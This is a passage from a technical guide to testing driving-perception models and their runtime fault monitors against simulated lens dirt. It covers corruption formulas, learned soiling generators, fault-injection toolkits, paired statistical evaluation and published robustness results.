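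If two overlapping spots each let through 40% of the light, their transmissions physically multiply, leaving 16%. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) instead keeps the darker of the two spots, which leaves 40%, to avoid unrealistically black regions.

### Four corruptions in Occluded nuScenes

nuScenes is a public driving dataset recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, released a version called Occluded nuScenes with four kinds of programmed camera damage. They adapted two of them, dirt and water blur, from an obstruction model by Baris, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*. The other two, scratches and soiling patterns, are new.

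| Corruption | Formula for the new pixel | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | I′ = clip(I + α(M₀ + M₁ + M₂), 0, 255) | Opacity α from 0.1 to 0.3, patch density |
| Water blur | I′ = (1 − α)Ĩ + αO, with Ĩ = I ∗ K | Opacity α of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Scratches | I′ = (1 − α(x, y))I + α(x, y)S | Choice of scratch texture |
| WoodScape patterns | I′ = I(1 − M′) + G ∗ (I · M′) | Blur kernel 15, 51, 101 or 251 pixels wide |

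Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 90, 120 and 210, and follow the middle one.

For dirt, the program divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid and projects patches at random within each cell. It weights each patch by the brightness of the region underneath, since dirt is more visible against a bright background. Three mask layers, M₀ to M₂, each get a random scale, rotation and position. The program multiplies their sum by α, adds it to the image and clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. Kumar and colleagues do not give the values in the masks, so take −200 for each layer, or −600 in total. At α = 0.1 the middle pixel drops by 60 to 60. At 0.2 it drops by 120 to 0, and at 0.3 it would reach −60, which the program clips to 0. (The caption of their overview figure attaches the grid to the rain effect, not to dirt, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.)

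This formula adds a value to each pixel, whereas real attenuation multiplies each pixel by a factor. With the same mask, the three pixels become 30, 60 and 150 at α = 0.1. This darkens them but leaves the differences between them unchanged, while real attenuation would have shrunk those differences. The brightness weighting partly corrects this. If the mask were exactly proportional to each pixel's own brightness, adding it would be the same as multiplying by a. But the weight follows the brightness of the region rather than each pixel, so fine detail inside a patch keeps its full contrast until the pixel values clip.

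The program adds water blur in two steps. It first smears the image along one direction with a kernel K, which it derives from a droplet pattern and rotates and scales at random. If three neighboring pixels have values 90, 120 and 210 and K weights them equally, the middle one becomes (90 + 120 + 210)/3 = 140. The program then mixes in a layer O of random droplets. With O = 240 at this pixel and α = 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 240 = 160. α controls only the second step, so even the mildest level contains the full smear. At α = 0, this pixel would still change from 120 to 140.

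Kumar and colleagues took freely available online pictures of scratch marks, removed the backgrounds, and laid the marks over the frame, using each picture's transparency as α(x, y). Where a scratch has the value 230 and α is 0.7, the middle pixel becomes 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 230 = 197. This has the same form as the optical equation, with a = 1 − α and b = αS. But the formula does not put the scratch out of focus, which is why the cracked-lens routine by Hefny and colleagues blurs the area around each crack.

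The last corruption takes its shapes from WoodScape, a dataset of fisheye images from Valeo in which annotators outlined real dirt. Beránek and colleagues describe it as the first published soiling dataset. The program turns each outline into a mask of zeros and ones, softens its edges to get M′, and blurs the picture inside it with a Gaussian kernel G. Well inside the mask, M′ is 1 and each pixel becomes an average of its surroundings, which is 140 in the three-pixel example. The blur doesn't darken the image or add stray light. The shapes are those of real mud, but the effect is closer to mist on the glass, which is how Kumar and colleagues present it. A 15-pixel kernel leaves most cars recognisable, while a 251-pixel kernel can blur out a distant cyclist completely.

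### Unequal steps between severity levels

The levels 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 look evenly spaced, but they are settings in a formula. To see how much the images had changed, Kumar and colleagues computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004. It compares two images in small windows:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2κ + C₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the pixels in the clean window, μ′ and σ′² are the same for the altered window, and κ is the covariance between the two. The small constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and the drop is 1 minus that score. Two identical images score 1, and a score near 0 means the images share almost no structure.

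| Corruption | Level 0.1 | Level 0.2 | Level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Water blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

These are mean drops over 5,000 random images per camera. The first level of dirt causes a drop of 0.43, the second adds 0.30 and the third adds only 0.15. Clipping would produce this pattern, because a pixel that has reached 0 can't get any darker. The first two levels of water blur cause almost the same drop, which fits a smear that is already at full strength at the lowest setting, but this does not explain the jump at 0.3. The heaviest water blur changes the picture about as much as the lightest dirt. Scratches, which have no levels, cause a mean drop of 0.34. WoodScape patterns cause a mean drop of only 0.074, but this is an average over all four kernel sizes, so it hides the difference between the mildest and the strongest.

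A chart with a severity axis marked "1, 2, 3" would therefore be misleading. If a sentinel raises no more alarms at the second level of water blur than at the first, the images at those levels may simply be nearly identical. If it does better on dirt than on WoodScape patterns, the dirt test was far easier.

The mean drop in score also gives a rough lower limit on how much of the frame the dirt covers. If clean windows score 1 and dirty windows score about 0, a mean drop of 0.88 requires dirt over about 88% of the frame, and the "light" level requires about 43%. A single patch of mud over 2% of the frame, like the eight patches out of 400 in the earlier example, would lower the score by only about 0.02, and none of the three dirt levels tests a sentinel on a patch that small.

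SSIM is a better scale than the labels, but it is biased because the same dirt lowers it more over textured scenes than over smooth ones. In a window with a mean of 120, the dirt from the first example (a = 0.4, b = 50) lowers SSIM by 0.29 if the scene is textured, with a standard deviation of 20, but by only 0.04 if it is smooth, such as an overcast sky with a standard deviation of 2. SSIM also doesn't measure whether a window contains a cyclist or a hedge. It can help a tester choose levels that are evenly spaced in appearance, for instance by adjusting α until the mean drop reaches 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but equal drops need not be equally hard for the monitored model.

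### Generators that learn from real dirt

Formulas can produce only the kinds of dirt that someone has specified. The alternative is to train a network on photographs of real dirt, which Valeo's engineers had collected. They put dirt on the lens in a random pattern, had drivers take the car out for a while, and repeated this several times. The process was slow and could not cover every kind of road. It also gave them no clean version of each dirty frame, so they could not measure how the dirt had changed the image.

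Uřičář and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN, which doesn't need matched clean and dirty images of the same scene. One of its two networks turns clean images into dirty ones, and the other turns them back. Training penalises the networks if an image that goes through both differs from the original. To save memory, the team worked at a quarter of the full width and height. The dirt often looked realistic, but the network changed the whole image, including streets and cars that no dirt covered. This would ruin a comparison of clean and dirty images, because the detector might fail on a changed car nowhere near the dirt.

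Their first solution keeps the generated dirt and discards the rest:

1. Translate the clean image I into a dirty one, I_s.
2. Run a segmentation network, which they had trained on real dirt, to find the dirt in I_s.
3. Soften the edges of this region to get a mask m with values between 0 and 1.
4. Enlarge I_s and m to full size with a further network.
5. Combine them: Î = (1 − m) · I + m · I_s.

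Where the mask m is 0, the original pixels are unchanged. The last step again matches the optical equation, with a = 1 − m and b = m · I_s. The mask also labels where the dirt is, without manual annotation. The method suits opaque dirt but handles water badly, because a drop bends light from other parts of the scene.

A clean image contains no information about where dirt should go, so this pipeline can't control the pattern. DirtyGAN, their second system, adds a variational autoencoder trained on outlines of real dirt. It can combine the codes z₁ and z₂ of two similar real patterns into a new code, z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂, and decode that into a new outline. The CycleGAN then paints dirt only inside the outline. Moving α gradually from 0 to 1 changes the pattern's shape over time, which can imitate water running down the glass.

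Uřičář and colleagues used the first pipeline to make a dirty version of 10,000 WoodScape images, and also made one of Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes. Adding 8,000 generated images to 8,000 real ones when training a soiling detector raised its accuracy on real dirt from 73.95% to 91.71%, which is the 18% improvement mentioned earlier. Training on generated images alone gave clearly worse results.

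A learned generator reproduces the biases of its training data. If all the real dirt in that data was mud from a few drives, the generator will produce similar mud. Testers should also avoid testing a soiling detector on images from the same generator that produced the detector's training set, since the detector may have learned to recognise that generator's artifacts.

### Toolkits with schedules and severity searches

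Early software libraries produced one damaged image at a time. In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci catalogued the ways a car's camera can fail and wrote a library that generates the corresponding images. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors* lists 30 sources of disturbance and models two it considers always present: obstruction and distortion by the windscreen. Newer toolkits add timing and records.

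A group at the Politecnico di Milano released a set of 94 routines that imitate sensor faults: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the camera routines by cause. Fifteen imitate hardware damage, such as a cracked lens, 13 imitate environmental effects, such as deposits on the protective window, 4 imitate faulty calibration, and 6 imitate software errors. The remaining three combine causes, such as a crack that lets in moisture. Routines whose effect can vary in strength have four severity levels, from mild to extreme.

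The toolkit applies faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. A user can list the bursts in a file or let the program draw them at random within limits on their number, their length and the share of faulty frames. The program can leave clean frames at the beginning and end of a sequence for sentinels that compare each frame with recent ones. For every frame, it records the fault, its severity, the burst it belongs to and the random seeds. The seeds let anyone who has the clean frame rebuild the damaged one exactly.

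Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated its severity levels against physically degraded sensors, which is also a weakness of the levels in Occluded nuScenes. For most routines, they increase the parameters from one level to the next. They advise users to read results as evidence of a system's sensitivity, not as safety figures, and this advice applies to nearly every generator in this section.

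SLAM Adversarial Lab serves a different task, simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot works out its own path while it builds a map of its surroundings. Hefny and colleagues argue that severities should have real-world units, so they set fog by visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour. They found no such unit for dirt, so they set it by the number of particles (15, 40, 80 or 150). Size, opacity and colour are separate settings.

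A particle count doesn't determine how much of the frame is covered. If each spot covers 0.5% of the frame and lands at random, N spots together cover a share of about 1 − 0.995^N.

| Particles | Coverage if each spot covers 0.5% | Coverage if each covers 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 18% | 4% |
| 80 | 33% | 8% |
| 150 | 53% | 14% |

With the larger spots, increasing the number of particles tenfold increases coverage about sevenfold, because later spots often land on earlier ones. The same number of particles can also produce very different amounts of dirt depending on their size, so a paper that reports particle count should also report particle size.

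The toolkit can also search for the severity at which a system fails. The user sets a limit, such as a position error of 1.5 metres, and the program tests both ends of a severity range, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change from pass to fail. In night-time fog, one SLAM system's error rose from 0.3 metres when visibility was 24 metres to 28.3 metres when visibility was 21 metres. The search found this threshold in 8 trials, while a sweep in equal steps would have needed 37. Testing at visibilities of 200, 50, 20 and 10 metres would have shown only that the system failed somewhere between 50 and 20 metres.

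Halving works only if the error keeps rising with severity, which it may not do with dirt. The same SLAM system had an error of 0.143 metres with 15 particles and 0.134 metres with 150. Where the spots land can matter more than how many there are, so a search over dirt should test each severity with several random patterns and average the errors.

### Order, seeds and placement

The steps should follow the path of the light and then of the data:

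1. Load the frame at the camera's full resolution.
2. Add any weather, since rain and fog lie in front of the lens.
3. Add the lens dirt and clip the values to the permitted range.
4. Compress the frame, if the vehicle compresses its video.
5. Resize, crop and normalise it separately for the monitored model and for the sentinel.

Swapping steps 2 and 3 draws raindrops in front of the mud. SLAM Adversarial Lab combines effects in order, and one of its example configurations lists lens dirt before rain, so users should check which one ends up on top. Compression comes after the dirt because in a real car the image sent over the cable is already dirty. Baris and colleagues found that networks that tolerated strong compression of clean images lost accuracy when the images were also obstructed.

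Resizing a frame before adding dirt changes the effect of the dirt settings. A 51-pixel blur spans 2% of a frame 2,448 pixels wide, the width of the camera images that Possenti and colleagues used, but 8% of the same frame shrunk to 612 pixels. Normalising first causes a worse problem, because it usually subtracts the training set's average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. Pixels darker than average become negative, and a dirt routine that clips at 0 would raise them all to the average. Adding the dirt before either step also ensures that the model and the sentinel receive the same damage, even if they resize the frame differently.

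Every random choice should come from a recorded seed. It also helps to reuse one pattern across all severities. If each level has its own pattern, a "light" frame may cover a cyclist while the "heavy" one leaves the cyclist visible, and the results mix the effect of severity with luck. The tester should choose the seeds before looking at any results. Possenti and colleagues picked the most striking of 100 seeds for some of their lidar and radar pictures, and report doing so for illustration only. Choosing seeds this way in a test would bias the error rates.

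In synthetic video, mud has to stay in the same place from frame to frame. Suppose a patch covers 2% of the image and a cyclist occupies a small, fixed spot in the image for three seconds, or 30 frames. If the patch stays in place, there is a 2% chance that it hides her for the full three seconds. If the program redraws the patch at random in each frame, there is a 2% chance that it hides her in any one frame, but it will almost certainly never hide her for long, and a tracker can bridge a gap of one frame. Redrawing also makes the patch flicker, which gives the sentinel a signal that real mud wouldn't. Both toolkits therefore hold the pattern still, and the Milan toolkit redraws only faults that really change from frame to frame. On a car with several cameras, each lens needs its own pattern, since mud rarely lands in the same place on all of them.

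Brightness weighting, which Occluded nuScenes uses for its dirt, conflicts with this rule. The weight depends on the scene, so even a patch in a fixed position changes in strength as the car drives from shade into sunlight. Multiplying by a fixed map *a* avoids this.

Finally, coverage and opacity need separate settings. A patch of dirt that covers 10% of the frame and blocks 90% of the light there removes 9% of the light overall, as does a film that covers 90% of the frame and blocks 10%. The patch can hide a cyclist, while the film leaves everything visible but slightly faint. The dirt levels in Occluded nuScenes change opacity and patch density together, so a user can't tell which of them caused an error. Combining three coverages (say 2%, 10% and 30%) with three opacities (say 30%, 60% and 100%) gives nine conditions and separates the two effects.

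### Labels for objects under the dirt

Kumar and colleagues keep every original nuScenes label so that existing evaluation software still works. A car completely hidden by dirt therefore still counts as one the detector should find. This is fair to a system that also has radar and lidar, or a second camera with a clear view, but unfair to a detector that has only the dirty image.

Uřičář and colleagues instead merge the dirt mask into the scene labels. For a network that labels every pixel, the correct label for a muddy area can then become "soiling" instead of "road" or "cyclist". This suits a study of how well the network handles the visible part of the scene, but it is the wrong rule for judging alarms.

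In a hypothetical set of 100 muddy frames, each with one cyclist, the detector misses the cyclist in 20. Mud hides the cyclist completely in 12 of these and partly in the other 8. The sentinel raises an alarm on all 12 fully hidden cases, 3 of the 8 partly hidden ones, and no other frames.

| | Label kept | Label deleted when wholly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Frames the detector gets wrong | 20 | 8 |
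| Safety gain | 15% | 3% |
| Residual hazard | 5% | 5% |
| Availability cost | 0% | 12% |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 37.5% |

Deleting the labels turns the 12 most useful alarms into false ones, although the detector, the sentinel and the images stay the same. Keeping the labels also has a drawback, because no detector could have avoided 12 of the 20 errors from this image alone. The tester should report those 12 separately. Otherwise, a change in the amount of mud will look like a change in the quality of the detector.

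This is easy because the generator has the value of a at every pixel. For each object, the program can compute the share of its pixels where a falls below some limit, such as 0.1, and store that share with the label. The tester can then sort objects into visible, partly hidden and wholly hidden without an annotator looking at the images again. The limit is a judgement and belongs in the write-up.

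Testers who don't check the boxes around partly hidden objects can record a miss when the detector found the object. If mud covers the left half of a cyclist, the detector may draw an accurate box around the right half, while the original label encloses all of her. The smaller box covers half the area of the larger one, so their intersection over union is 0.5. This counts as a miss under the limit of 0.7 that Dario and colleagues use, but just passes under the more common limit of 0.5.

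## Comparing the model's errors on clean and corrupted images

A tester who has a clean and a dirty copy of every frame can run the monitored model on both and count the errors that the dirt adds. This step does not use the sentinel.

### The same frame twice

Comparing clean frames with dirty frames of different scenes would mix the effect of the dirt with the effect of the scene. If the clean frames came from a motorway and the dirty ones from a town centre, the detector would probably make more errors on the town frames even with a clean lens, because a town has more small and half-hidden objects.

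A paired design avoids this. For frame i, let e(xᵢ) be 1 if the model is wrong on the clean copy and 0 if it is right, and let e(x′ᵢ) be the same for the corrupted copy. The effect of the dirt on that frame is

dᵢ = e(x′ᵢ) − e(xᵢ)

For each frame i, dᵢ is 1 if the dirt turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 if it changes neither. A frame that the model gets wrong with or without dirt contributes 0, so the difficulty of the scene cancels out. The average of dᵢ over all frames is the rise in the error rate.

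The clean and corrupted copies of each image must differ only in the dirt. The model's weights, the input size, the confidence threshold, the labels and the rule for calling a frame wrong must also stay the same. File formats can introduce another difference between the copies. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, saved their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which added slight compression damage to the intended corruption. Saving the clean copies the same way would cancel most of that effect.

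Images with real dirt can also be paired with clean ones. *CLP*, a dataset of pictures taken through contaminated lens protectors, includes aligned clean images as targets for restoring the degraded ones.

### A worked example with 1,000 frames

Suppose a tester has 1,000 paired frames and counts a frame as wrong if the detector makes an error that matters for driving, such as missing a cyclist in the car's path. The counts below are invented for illustration.

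| | Right when corrupted | Wrong when corrupted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 740 | 180 | 920 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| **Total** | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The error rate triples from 8% on clean images to 24% on corrupted ones, a rise of 16 percentage points. Of the 1,000 images, 180 went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right, which gives the same increase: (180 − 20)/1,000 = 16%.

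Reporting only the 240 errors on corrupted frames would suggest that the dirt caused all of them, although the detector also fails on 60 of those frames when they are clean. The tester should still check whether the error is the same in both copies of each of these 60 frames, since the detector might miss a van in the clean copy and a cyclist in the dirty one. The 20 frames that the detector gets right only when they are corrupted aren't necessarily a mistake in the test. Mud can hide a poster that the detector had taken for a pedestrian, or lower the confidence of a false box to just below the threshold.

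McNemar's test checks whether such a rise could be chance. It ignores the 800 frames where nothing changed, since they carry no information about the direction of the effect. If dirt made the model neither better nor worse overall, each of the 200 changed frames would be equally likely to go either way, and the tester would expect about 100 of each. With b newly wrong and c newly right frames, the statistic is

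(b − c)²/(b + c) = (180 − 20)²/200 = 128

Chance alone would push it above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 128 would be overwhelming evidence if the frames were independent.

Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is 16 ± 2.6 points. Two separate sets of 1,000 frames with the same error rates would give 16 ± 3.1 points, and matching the paired test's precision would take nearly 50% more frames in each set.

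### Frames from one drive

Both the test and the interval treat every frame as independent evidence, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If mud hides a cyclist in one frame, it probably still hides her half a second later.

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) used the 6,019 validation samples of nuScenes. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has two samples a second, so these samples come from only about 150 scenes.

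Suppose that the 1,000 frames in the example come from 25 scenes of 40 frames each. If the values of dᵢ within a scene have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average grows by a factor of about

1 + (40 − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 12.7. The 1,000 frames then carry as much information as about 79 independent ones, the interval widens to roughly 16 ± 9 points, and the statistic falls from 128 to about 10. If the frames of a scene nearly always changed together, the factor would approach 40 and the statistic would fall to about 3.2, below 3.84, even though the table of counts would be the same.

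The tester doesn't need to know ρ, because resampling whole scenes takes it into account:

1. Draw 25 scenes at random from the 25, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every frame of each drawn scene, with its clean and corrupted copies together.
3. Compute the rise in the error rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling single frames would again make the result look more precise than it is. If several scenes come from one drive, the tester should resample drives. The test also needs varied dirt patterns, because if all 25 scenes share one mud pattern, resampling the scenes can't measure how much the result depends on where the mud landed.

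A large set of images can come from only a few scenes. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026), a simulation study from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, paired 7,288 clean frames with about 72,880 muddy ones. All of them come from six scenes. Two of those scenes make up 60% of the frames and show the same residential area in dry and rainy weather.

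### Sorting the errors

An error profile breaks down a model's errors by type, object and part of the image. For object detectors, a common starting point is *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox that sorts errors into six types according to how much each predicted box overlaps a true one. The table uses TIDE's usual thresholds for intersection over union (IoU), 0.5 for a match and 0.1 for background.

| Error | Rule | Example with mud |
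|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | IoU at least 0.5, wrong label | A half-covered cyclist becomes a "pedestrian" |
| Poor localisation | Right label, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A box surrounds the visible third of a car |
| Both | Wrong label, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A box labelled "car" surrounds the visible third of a lorry |
| Duplicate | A better-scoring box already matches the object | One bus gets two boxes |
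| False detection | IoU at most 0.1 with every object | A smear becomes a "pedestrian" |
| Missed object | No box, and no class or localisation error already accounts for it | Mud hides a cyclist completely |

Under the last rule, a cyclist with a badly placed box counts as a localisation error rather than a miss. A safety test should therefore also report recall, the share of all true objects that the detector finds.

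These error types describe what is wrong with the output, not what caused it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced most of *TIDE*'s localisation errors to the part of the detector that assigns classes, rather than the part that draws boxes. If dirt adds many localisation errors, retraining the detector to draw better boxes may therefore not help.

The profile should also record the model's confidence in its wrong answers. Ten false detections at 0.95 confidence are a bigger problem than ten at 0.55, because a higher threshold would remove those at 0.55, while a sentinel that relies on confidence is unlikely to catch those at 0.95. Missed objects have no confidence score, so *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), which estimates an error probability for each predicted box, counts them separately.

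Finally, the tester can group objects by how much of each one the dirt covers, which the generator stored with the label when it added the dirt. The next table follows 1,000 invented objects through the clean and corrupted copies. Each object is in the same row for both columns, so "wholly hidden" objects are those that mud completely covers in the corrupted copy.

| Cover in the corrupted copy | Objects | Missed when clean | Missed when corrupted | Extra misses |
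|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 900 | 54 (6%) | 81 (9%) | 27 |
| Partly hidden | 70 | 7 (10%) | 35 (50%) | 28 |
| Wholly hidden | 30 | 3 (10%) | 30 (100%) | 27 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 64 (6.4%) | 146 (14.6%) | 82 |

Each row accounts for about a third of the extra misses. No detector could find the wholly hidden objects, but a better one might find some of the partly hidden ones. The extra misses among visible objects show that dirt can affect the network's response to parts of the image that the dirt doesn't cover. A sentinel that looks only for dirt directly over an object would not warn of these misses.

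### How one average hides a change

Dirt often makes a detector less confident in everything, so fewer boxes clear the threshold. The detector then reports fewer false objects and misses more real ones. The F1 score, a common summary, can stay the same throughout:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of misses. Take 100 real objects.

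| | Found | Missed | False detections | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 10 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0.75 |

F1 is the same on the clean and corrupted images, although the model misses two and a half times as many objects on the corrupted ones. The comparison should list false detections and misses in separate columns, because a false detection may cause needless braking while a miss may cause a collision.

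Most detector papers report mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, the tester sorts all boxes of one class by confidence and works down the list, noting the precision (the share of boxes so far that match an object) and the recall at each step. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the classes.

mAP uses confidence only to rank the boxes, so it may not change when confidence falls uniformly. If dirt multiplied every confidence by 0.7, mAP would stay the same, but a box at 0.9 would drop to 0.63, too low for the runway detector described earlier to report it. A tester should count errors at the threshold the vehicle will use, and also report mAP for comparison with other work.

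### Error against severity

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern for this kind of test. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and called the result ImageNet-C. It contains noise, blur, fog, frost and similar effects, but no mud. To compare classifiers, they divided each one's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

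CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the model's error divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and usually given as a percentage. The division keeps corruptions that are hard for every network from dominating the average.

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on clean images. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error rates E₀ and A₀:

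Relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E₀) / Σₛ (A(s, c) − A₀)

Suppose a new network's error rate rises from 10% on clean images to an average of 40% under fog, while AlexNet's rises from 40% to 60%. The new network's CE is 40/60 = 67%, lower than AlexNet's 100%, but its relative CE is 30/20 = 150% because fog adds 30 points to its error rate and only 20 to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a milder version of this pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%, yet relative robustness hardly changed. Relative CE is the closer counterpart of the 16-point rise in the example, because both count only the errors that the corruption adds.

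The average also hides large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) likewise found that many driving models had particular trouble with darkness and snow.

Averaging over severities loses the shape of the curve. Both of these invented models have an error rate of 8% on clean frames.

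| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| Model B | 16% | 18% | 20% | 22% | 24% | 20% |

Models A and B have the same corruption error (CE) and the same relative CE. Model A needs little protection until the dirt reaches level 5, where its error rate rises sharply. Model B makes twice as many errors under the lightest dirt as on clean images, but worsens only slowly after that. A threshold that suits one model would work badly for the other, so the tester should plot error against severity for each corruption, starting from the clean error rate and using the same frames throughout.

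Kumar and colleagues measured a curve with a sharp bend in the lidar half of their BEVFusion experiment. BEVFusion detects objects from cameras and lidar, but here it used lidar alone while the researchers deleted a growing share of the laser points. Its mAP fell from 64.7 to 56.9 when they deleted 60% of the points, and from 48.1 to 34.1 when they raised the share from 80% to 90%. They tested camera soiling at only one setting, so there is no matching curve for dirty lenses.

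The Hungarian mud study tested six families of object detectors, mostly versions of YOLO, at ten levels of mud. It measured the mud on each frame as the share of pixels whose brightness differed from the clean copy by more than a set amount. Each model's robustness index is 1 minus the average of its relative losses in recall, F1 and two forms of mAP.

Robustness fell as the mud spread, but not steadily. Several families did unusually badly at about 12% coverage. To explain this, the researchers computed how much of the mud lay near the centre of the frame. With D equal to 1 on a muddy pixel and 0 elsewhere, and a weight w that falls off with distance from the centre, their index is

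CCI = Σ D·w / Σ w

It also peaked at 12%, and was lower at around 10% and 14%. Mud in the center of the image is a plausible cause, since the road ahead usually fills that part of a front camera's view. But the simulator placed the mud at random, and other differences between the levels may have contributed. Moving one patch of mud across otherwise identical frames would test this explanation directly.

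The smallest models in every family lost the most performance, although they had seemed adequate on clean images. Medium-sized models held up nearly as well as the largest. A result for one model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another, even within the same family. The robustness index shares F1's weakness of combining misses with false detections, and *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* recommends analysing the two separately in future work.

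### Measured losses behind a dirty lens

Kumar and colleagues ran three driving systems on Occluded nuScenes to check that it is hard enough to be useful. All three turn the camera images into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the car's surroundings seen from above.

| System | Task and measure | Clean | Occluded | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBEV | Vehicle segmentation, IoU | 47.4 | 34.3 | 28% |
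| BEVCar | Map segmentation, mean IoU | 70.9 | 60.1 | 15% |
| BEVFusion | Object detection, mAP | 56.6 | 48.6 | 14% |

Every system performs worse under occlusion, but the last column can't be used to rank their robustness because the tasks and measures differ. Each row also gives a single figure for "occlusion" without specifying the type, the severity or the sensors in use.

The two numbers in the SimpleBEV row are IoU for vehicles. They match the camera-only result in *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (January 2025) for WoodScape soiling patterns blurred with the largest kernel, 251 pixels wide. The researchers also covered random squares of each image, and repeated both tests with other sensors switched on.

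| Sensors | Clean | Random squares | Blurred soiling | Loss from soiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 47.4 | 40.6 | 34.3 | 13.1 points (28%) |
| Cameras and radar | 55.7 | 49.6 | 43.1 | 12.6 points (23%) |
| Cameras and lidar | 60.8 | 57.3 | 50.3 | 10.5 points (17%) |
| All three | 64.5 | 58.3 | 54.5 | 10.0 points (16%) |

The researchers emphasise the percentages, which suggest that extra sensors nearly halve the loss in score. Measured in points, the loss shrinks less, from 13.1 to 10.0, and much of the fall in the percentage comes from the higher starting score. The more practical benefit is that cameras and lidar with dirty lenses still score higher (50.3) than clean cameras alone (47.4).

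The squares cost the camera-only system about half as much as the blurred patterns. A sentinel that reacts to the squares' sharp edges could therefore raise more alarms on the less harmful corruption. (The squares and the patterns may also cover different areas, which would account for some of the gap.)

These scores don't show whether the system missed vehicles or detected ones that weren't there. If 1,000 cells of a map contain vehicles, finding 343 of them with no false cells gives an IoU of 34.3%, but so does finding 600 of them with 750 false cells (600/(1,000 + 750) = 34.3%). The example pictures show vehicles vanishing under the dirt, which suggests misses, but a few pictures aren't enough to determine what proportion of the errors were misses.

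BEVFusion's row is harder to interpret because 56.6 is not among the results of the BEVFusion study that the dataset paper cites for this task. In that study, soiling cut the camera-only version from 35.6 to 20.9 mAP, a loss of 41%. When clean lidar was added, soiling cut mAP only from 68.5 to 65.7, or 4%. Both versions used the same network, frames and type of dirt, so the profile depends on the whole set of sensors, not just the camera network.

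The size of the loss also depends on the score used. The camera-only loss was 22% instead of 41% on the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with the accuracy of position, size and other properties of detected objects. A missed object lowers mAP but can't worsen the accuracy part, since there is no predicted box to measure.

Dirt can also interact with other parts of the camera system, such as video compression. Baris and colleagues tested vehicle detectors on H.264 video and found that they still worked at compression ratios of up to 70:1 on clean footage, but obstructions cut their accuracy by between 7% and 90%. Training on obstructed and compressed images improved performance by up to 35%, but the detectors still failed when obstruction affected more than 80% of the pixels. The researchers also mapped recall across the frame with the Spatial Recall Index, which shows where in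 the picture a detector misses vehicles.

*VALISENS* (2025), a project on sensor systems for automated driving, reports a similar decline in a testbed. As the camera's condition worsened in two steps, a YOLO-based detector's mAP fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28, and its F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.59 and then to 0.34. The team measured this because a high score at recognising camera faults doesn't measure how much those faults harm detection.

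None of these studies gives the counts needed to fill in the 1,000-frame table. Their averages don't show how many frames went from right to wrong, and none has a confidence interval that accounts for frames coming from the same scene. Anyone testing a sentinel will have to run the monitored model again and save its output for every frame.

### Why the model comes before the sentinel

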